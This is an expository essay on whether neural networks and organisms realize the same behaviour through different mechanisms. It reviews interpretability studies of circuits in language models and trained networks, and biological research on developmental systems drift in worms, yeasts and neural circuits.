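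*Same behavior, different mechanism* proves that for any recurrent network and any one delay, there is a feed-forward network with the same input-output behaviour at that delay, so behaviour at a single delay can never show that a network is recurrent. Recording only some of the units can be equally uninformative. In a similar system with two unrecorded units, recordings of the others depend only on the product of two numbers that measure how reliable the unrecorded units are, just as the output of the two-weight network depends only on the product of its weights. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand helps determine the individual numbers, which longer recordings can't do.

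### Whether a different head count is a different algorithm

The same work uses interchange interventions to measure circuit size, the smallest number of parts that an experimenter has to copy for the intervention to succeed more than 90% of the time. All 30 of its recurrent networks had six hidden units and answered with 100% accuracy. Circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

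The language models performed indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. The experimenters copied the outputs of attention heads, the separate units of attention in each layer, at the last word. OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, which another group had trained from different random starts, needed two.

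| Model | Success with the best two heads | Success with the best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Three of the retrained models | 95.6–97.5% | 99.7–99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| The other two retrained models | 90.5–90.7% | 99.0–99.2% | 2 | 3 |

The head counts depend on the threshold. At 90% the five retrained models look alike, but at 95% they fall into two groups. During the second half of one retrained model's training, its count at 95% went from two heads to three and back. Its accuracy hardly changed during that time, and its algorithm is unlikely to have changed twice.

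The number of heads measures how widely a network spreads some information at one point in the computation. If two heads in one model and three in another pass on the same information, the models may well share an algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* likewise describes adders whose circuits differed greatly in size but used the same general method.

The positions of the heads are a better clue. GPT-2 small's three heads are all in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), while each retrained model has one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. The models may therefore divide the computation differently, but showing this would require finding out what each head passes on. The retrained models were also trained on different data from GPT-2 small, so the difference may not be due to random initialization.

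### Many circuits in one language model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits for the same task within GPT-2. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between its parts and searched for small sets of connections that could do the task alone, with all the others set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. On the task with the names, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both got every answer right, and they shared only 96 connections.

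Chen and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that a model contains many mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads that take over only after damage. When they deleted the first circuit, the remaining network got only 46% of the answers right, about the same as guessing, even though it still contained 93% of the second circuit's connections. If the two circuits were independent mechanisms, the second should have kept working. Either it relies on the few connections they share, or other parts of the network interfere with it unless they too are switched off. The search also favoured circuits whose removal would ruin performance, so it was not designed to find independent circuits.

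The circuits also have more in common than the small overlap suggests. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which link the input to the output through one ordinary layer and one attention head, achieved 86.7%.

Chen and colleagues deny that these three connections are essential. When they split the task into two sentence patterns, they found good circuits for each pattern that used none of the three. But the right answer is always the name mentioned first in one pattern and the name mentioned second in the other. A circuit for a single pattern could therefore compute a different and easier function, choosing a name by its position without detecting which name is repeated.

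They also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Under certain assumptions, the scores are sums of contributions from many connections, and different subsets can have nearly the same sum. For example, a single contribution of 5 has the same sum as contributions of 3 and 2, or 4 and 1. This explains why a search finds many sufficient circuits, but a sum with many sufficient subsets can still be a single mechanism, as with the three units that each add 1.

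Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar on a smaller scale. He asked language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, and copied in the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer is Simba. This often changed the answer to Simba. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of 13 where its lead was larger. The comparison is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off between small and larger leads after seeing some of the results. A simple explanation is that fewer neurons can overturn a small lead. The number of sufficient subsets may therefore depend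 more on the size of the lead than on the number of mechanisms.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that circuits can differ even when the mechanism is the same, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five language models sequences in which a passage starts to repeat, so that after A B C D and later A B C the next item should be D. They searched for circuits separately with common and rare words and found different ones, 75 in all. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with equally common words also gave different circuits.

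A failure to find different mechanisms means little if the tests could not have detected them. To check whether their circuit tests could, Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Deleting parts of these networks confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the circuit tests then detected the difference.

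### One circuit with several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed equal numbers of examples from two tasks, addition and remembering which object was in which box, and ran a standard search for a single circuit. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

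| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| A mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the two separate circuits, even though it looks like one good explanation. Almost all of its connections (98%) also appear in at least one of the two.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks by comparing 136 pairs of task variants, which differed, for example, in the number of people in a sentence or the object to recall. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in 7 pairs, neither did. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that object but 0.27 on the eighth.

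Two mechanisms in one network are alternative realizers of the same function only if both can handle the same inputs. Even if the model recalls the first and eighth objects by different mechanisms, those mechanisms handle different inputs, so they don't meet this condition. Similarly, someone who knows 7 + 8 by heart and works out 47 + 85 on paper has a single method with two cases.

### How language models add

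Research on ordinary addition in language models shows how hard it can be to count mechanisms. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines a number's size with its position on several circles. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. In their account, models then add with a version of the clock algorithm.

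Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025). They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a result in a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" and deny that the network uses a single general algorithm for arithmetic.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum and another works out that its last digit is 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the only possible answer ending in 5 is 95.

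Differences between networks can't fully explain why these accounts differ, because the first two studies both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The accounts may describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers could supply the last digit, and the longer circle and the number's position along the helix could supply the approximate size. A neuron that takes these values as input could respond to a range of results and so look like a heuristic, much as a single unit in an adder can detect an approximate coset.

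The uniform-procedure and separate-rules accounts of addition could still turn out to conflict. Suppose an experimenter rotates the 10-number circle by a tenth of a turn. The last digit should change by one in every sum if the model uses a uniform procedure, but the change may appear in only some sums if it relies on many separate rules. Rai and colleagues compared five pairs of addition variants in Llama-3.1-8B. Three pairs transferred in both directions and two in one direction, so they found no clear sign of separate mechanisms. This doesn't refute Nikankin and colleagues, because one circuit can contain many heuristics.

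Each account may also be only partly right. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the strict standard of causal abstraction requires an algorithm and a network to correspond exactly, which makes it hard to reason about partial or imperfect explanations.

### What a claim of multiple realization should show

Polger and Shapiro's conditions define which differences count as multiple realization, but researchers also need a standard for showing that two trained networks differ in this way. These experiments suggest several requirements for that standard.

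1. **Repeated searches.** Researchers should search each network several times, with different examples and random starts. Circuits from two networks should differ more than circuits from repeated searches of one network.
2. **Suitable controls.** Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a model name capital cities, because setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.
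3. **Tests across networks.** Researchers should test the explanation of each network on the other, after allowing for trivial differences such as the order of the units. They should also show that the test detects a difference in networks built or trained to have one.
4. **Different predictions.** The two proposed mechanisms should predict different results for some intervention, and each network should behave as its own mechanism predicts. Moving an hour's point twice as far from the centre would be such a test for ideal clock and pizza networks.
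5. **Enough trials.** *Same behavior, different mechanism* simulated the usual practice of estimating a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts. With 100 prompts, this accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time.

The hardest part of showing that two networks use different algorithms is showing that the second network does not use the first one's algorithm. Finding a different algorithm in the second network isn't enough, because it might use both. One example can prove that some set of three heads suffices, but proving that no pair does requires testing every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions in the language models where experimenters tried it. Researchers can't test every algorithm in the same way, because they have no complete list of the possible ones. Li and colleagues'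 work on tracking a shuffle comes closer than most to ruling out an algorithm, because the models they classed as associative lacked the early parity signal that the other algorithm requires.

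## Developmental systems drift in biology

Biologists have long studied how a trait can stay the same while the mechanism behind it changes. In 1938 the embryologist Gavin de Beer suggested that the genes controlling a body part might be gradually replaced until few or none of the original ones were left. Kenneth Weiss and Stephanie Fullerton called this process phenogenetic drift in 2000, and John True and Eric Haag named it developmental systems drift in 2001.

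Selection preserves a useful trait by removing individuals that lack it, but it doesn't act directly on the genes. *Understanding developmental system drift* (McColgan and DiFrisco, 2024) describes two main ways the genes can change while the trait stays the same. In one, the mutations don't affect the trait. For example, if an ancestor has two mechanisms that can each produce the trait, some descendants can lose the first mechanism and others the second, and both groups will still have the trait.

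Developmental systems can also drift because some genes affect more than one trait. If selection favours a change in one trait, the mutations that produce it may disturb a second trait that was already well adapted. Selection then favours further mutations that restore the second trait, which ends up looking the same but with a different genetic basis. This only happens if the second trait is sensitive to genetic change, because otherwise the first mutations would not disturb it.

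### The vulva in two worms

*Antagonism of LIN-17/Frizzled and LIN-18/Ryk in Nematode Vulva Induction* (Wang and Sommer, 2011) compares two roundworms, the standard laboratory animal *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus*. Their last common ancestor lived 250 to 420 million years ago. In both, the vulva, through which the worm lays its eggs, develops from the same three cells. The middle cell forms the inner part, and its neighbours form the front and back.

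The three cells become a vulva only if they receive a signal. In *C. elegans*, a cell in the gonad releases an EGF-type growth factor, and the middle cell then signals to its neighbours. *P. pacificus* relies instead on a different family of signalling proteins, Wnt, from both the gonad and the tail. When *P. pacificus* worms lacked a protein that relays Wnt signals, 99% had no vulva.

Some other genes in the Wnt system look unimportant when researchers disable only one at a time, because the worm can compensate for the loss, as the language model did for missing layers. The vulva was normal in 83% of worms with a mutation in the gene for one Wnt protein and in 93% of worms with a mutation in the gene for one receptor, but in only 2% of worms with both mutations.

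*C. elegans* also has Wnt proteins, which do other jobs in the same cells. Biologists still debate whether they also help to induce the vulva. The two species therefore differ more in what their parts do than in which parts they have. Their anatomy also differs slightly, since the middle cell has eight descendants in *C. elegans* and six in *P. pacificus*. Having eight cells instead of six doesn't seem to require EGF instead of Wnt, though Bechtel and Mundale might take the difference as a sign that a finer description of the trait would reveal two traits.

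### How yeasts replaced an activator with a repressor

In yeasts, biologists have reconstructed the steps of such a change. Yeast cells come in two mating types, **a** and α, which mate to form a third cell type, **a**/α. A group of seven to ten genes has to be on in **a** cells and off in the other two types. In the yeast *Candida albicans*, an activator called **a**2, which only **a** cells make, turns these genes on. In baker's yeast, the genes are on unless a repressor called α2, which only the other two types make, turns them off. Both species therefore have the genes on only in **a** cells. Tsong and colleagues showed in 2006 that control by the activator evolved first.

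It is hard to see how evolution could have switched directly from one method to the other. If the activator had disappeared first, **a** cells could not have mated. If the genes had become active by default first, they would have been on in all three cell types.

In *Protein Modularity, Cooperative Binding, and Hybrid Regulatory States Underlie Transcriptional Network Diversification* (2012), Baker, Booth and colleagues traced the switch to an intermediate stage in which both methods worked at once. The activator was present only in **a** cells and the repressor only in the other two cell types, so the genes were on in **a** cells and off in the others. Since the two methods never conflicted, later species could lose either one. Baker's yeast lost the activator. The dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis* lost the new repression and went back to activation alone, while two other species still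 have features of both.

A gene needed few mutations to come under the repressor's control. The activator, **a**2, and the repressor, α2, both recognize the DNA letters TGT, but **a**2 also needs particular letters on one side of TGT, and α2 needs particular letters on the other. Baker and colleagues changed two letters in a control sequence from *C. albicans*, and the α2 of baker's yeast could then repress it. A control sequence could therefore start responding to the repressor while still responding to the activator.

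The repressor also had to change. The *C. albicans* version of α2 could repress these genes only after Baker and colleagues gave it two regions from the baker's yeast version, each of which binds a partner protein. One region alone was not enough. This looks puzzling because neither region would have helped repress these genes without the other, or without the right control sequences.

Britton, Sorrells and Johnson (2020), in *Protein-coding changes preceded cis-regulatory gains in a newly evolved transcription circuit*, found a likely answer in *Wickerhamomyces anomalus*, a yeast whose lineage split off before the switch. Its α2 already has both regions but uses them for an older function, repressing a different set of genes after mating. The activator still controls the genes that **a** cells need. Without it, **a** cells' mating rate fell from at least 71% to less than 0.2%, whereas α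 cells without α2 mated normally. The repressor therefore changed millions of years before the control sequences did. Britton and colleagues think these early changes were probably neutral, though they can't rule out some advantage.

Selection for mating, the kind of cause that Block and Papineau emphasize, explains why both yeasts turn on the right genes, but explaining why one uses an activator and the other a repressor requires knowing their history.

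### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Nerve circuits can also produce the same behaviour with different settings. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this in 2004 with models of the pyloric circuit, which controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) describes a model of this circuit in which three cells, linked by seven inhibitory connections, fire in a repeating sequence.

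*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of simpler model circuits that all fire in the same order with similar timing. Each circuit has 15 adjustable parameters, and seven of these varied over more than 94% of their allowed range. A change in one parameter may still require changes in others, but the sample was too small to check. Many combinations of parameter values work in these models, though this isn't evidence that any species has drifted from one to another.

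### What happens when different mechanisms mix

Schiffman and Ralph (2021), in *System drift and speciation*, asked what happens when two populations with the same trait but different mechanisms interbreed. They modelled a gene network as a linear system:

rate of change of κ = Aκ + Bu

φ = Cκ

Here κ lists the concentrations of the molecules in a cell, relative to their starting levels, u is the input from the environment, and φ is the trait that selection acts on. The matrix A describes how strongly the molecules speed up or slow down one another's production. For any invertible matrix V, replacing A with VAV⁻¹, B with VB and C with CV⁻¹ leaves the trait unchanged for every input. The changes cancel as they did with the matrix Q in Braun and colleagues' two-layer networks. The number of independent ways to do this grows with the square of the number of molecules. Even more changes are possible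 if the network contains parts that the input can't affect or that have no effect on the trait.

One of their examples has two genes, with concentrations x and y, and only x matters for survival. A brief signal raises both to 1, and then they follow these rules:

| | Rate of change of x | Rate of change of y |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | y | −x |
| Population 2 | 2x − y | 5x − 2y |
| Their hybrid | x | 2x − y |

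In both populations, x rises and falls along the same curve, sin t + cos t, but y increases x in the first population and decreases it in the second. Schiffman and Ralph assume that offspring have the average of their parents' coefficients, so in the hybrid the two effects cancel and x keeps growing. After one full cycle, x is back at 1 in both parents but has reached about 535 in the hybrid.

These parents probably differ more than two diverging populations would. With smaller differences, the problem appears mainly a generation later. If the parents' coefficients differ by only about 0.1, x still oscillates in their offspring, with a period just 0.2% shorter. But the next generation can inherit some coefficients entirely from one population and the rest from the other. In one such combination, the swings in x grow by a third every cycle. For small differences, the error is proportional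 to the square of the difference between the parents in the first generation, and to the difference itself in the second.

A real example is a stretch of fruit fly DNA that turns on a gene in one stripe of the embryo. Its sequence differs in many places between two species. Either version works in *Drosophila melanogaster*, but hybrids of the two don't.

Schiffman and Ralph estimate that drift alone could make populations substantially incompatible within a number of generations comparable to the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals. They acknowledge evidence against such a large role for drift. Earlier simulations gave only equivocal support for new species arising this way. Experimenters have also shrunk laboratory populations to strengthen random drift, but most of these populations did not become reproductively isolated. Their model is also linear, which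 real gene networks generally are not.

### How biologists establish drift

Developmental systems drift requires both a difference in mechanism between two species and a homologous trait, meaning one that both species inherited from a common ancestor. McColgan and DiFrisco give the example of two *Heliconius* butterflies with matching wing patterns. The patterns evolved separately, so differences in how the two species produce them don't count as drift. But both species use the gene *optix* for red colouring, and McColgan and DiFrisco count the divergence in its regulation as drift because they consider the patterning genes homologous.

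Comparing related species can show how much their development has changed. According to *Comparative transcriptomics in serial organs uncovers early and pan-organ developmental changes* (2025), the lower molars of mice and hamsters have changed shape much less during evolution than the upper molars. Yet gene activity during development has diverged for 21.4% of genes in the lower molars, compared with 17.5% in the upper ones. Such measurements don't show which of these genes affect tooth shape.

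Experiments provide better evidence of developmental systems drift. McColgan and DiFrisco describe one in which researchers silenced 1,333 corresponding genes in *C. elegans* and a close relative. The effects seemed to differ for 679 genes, but after further analysis, only 91 had likely changed function. Researchers can also move DNA between species. Two sea squirt species have corresponding control sequences that produce the same pattern of gene activity, each in its own species. When researchers swapped the sequences, only one worked in the other species.

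Drift makes it risky to apply findings about one species to another. For example, more than 20% of the genes that humans need to survive to puberty or to reproduce are not essential in mice, and drift may be part of the reason. McColgan and DiFrisco suggest using the evolutionary distance between two species to estimate how much their genes are likely to differ. This is a more flexible answer than Kim's, because evidence from one species weakens for more distant relatives instead of becoming worthless as soon as the mechanism changes.

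### Do trained networks drift?

These biologists were writing about organisms, so applying their theory to trained networks extends it. The two cases are similar in that training without regularization, like selection, depends only on what the system does, and many settings of a network's weights produce the same behavior.

But independently trained networks have no common ancestor that could already do the task. Two adders start from random weights and learn to add separately, which biologists would call convergence. McColgan and DiFrisco don't find it surprising when convergent traits have different genetic causes, so disc and torus networks are more like the butterflies' wing patterns than the worms' vulvas. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT did have a common ancestor, but even they learned to judge whether one sentence implies another only after they had separated.

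Continued training is a closer parallel. Researchers could copy a network that has learned to add, train the copies separately, and check whether their mechanisms diverge while they keep getting every sum right. However, gradient descent doesn't change weights at random, as mutation changes genes. For example, a network that computes 6x by multiplying by 1 and then by 6 has zero error, so further training without weight decay doesn't change its weights. With weak weight decay, both weights move towards √6, or about 2.45. The weights of a network that multiplies by 2 and then by 3 move towards the same value, so the two mechanisms become more alike instead of drifting apart.

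Larger networks may behave differently, since the standard loss for adders never reaches exactly zero and their weights keep moving. A short experiment might also miss slow changes. Van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans (2026), in *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development*, simulated the evolution of gene networks in plants. Some essential interactions between genes lasted for thousands of generations but were later lost, while changes elsewhere in the network made up for them.

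Averaging the weights of two networks is analogous to interbreeding, not drift. Schiffman and Ralph use the same operation to model offspring, and in both cases it can fail because effects with opposite signs cancel. But related populations have corresponding genes by descent, while the units of separately trained networks first have to be matched. Copies of one trained network avoid this problem, at least at first, so Juneja and colleagues' result for the BERT copies is a closer parallel to hybrids. They found that the loss was high between the weights of copies from different clusters.

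The hybrids also complicate the view that most differences in mechanism are trivial, because a difference can be trivial while two systems stay separate but matter a great deal once their parts are combined. The two oscillating populations differ only by a matrix V. Applying V to one of them would make the two match exactly, and their average would then work perfectly, so by that standard they have the same mechanism. But real parents can't apply V before they breed, and their offspring don't oscillate.
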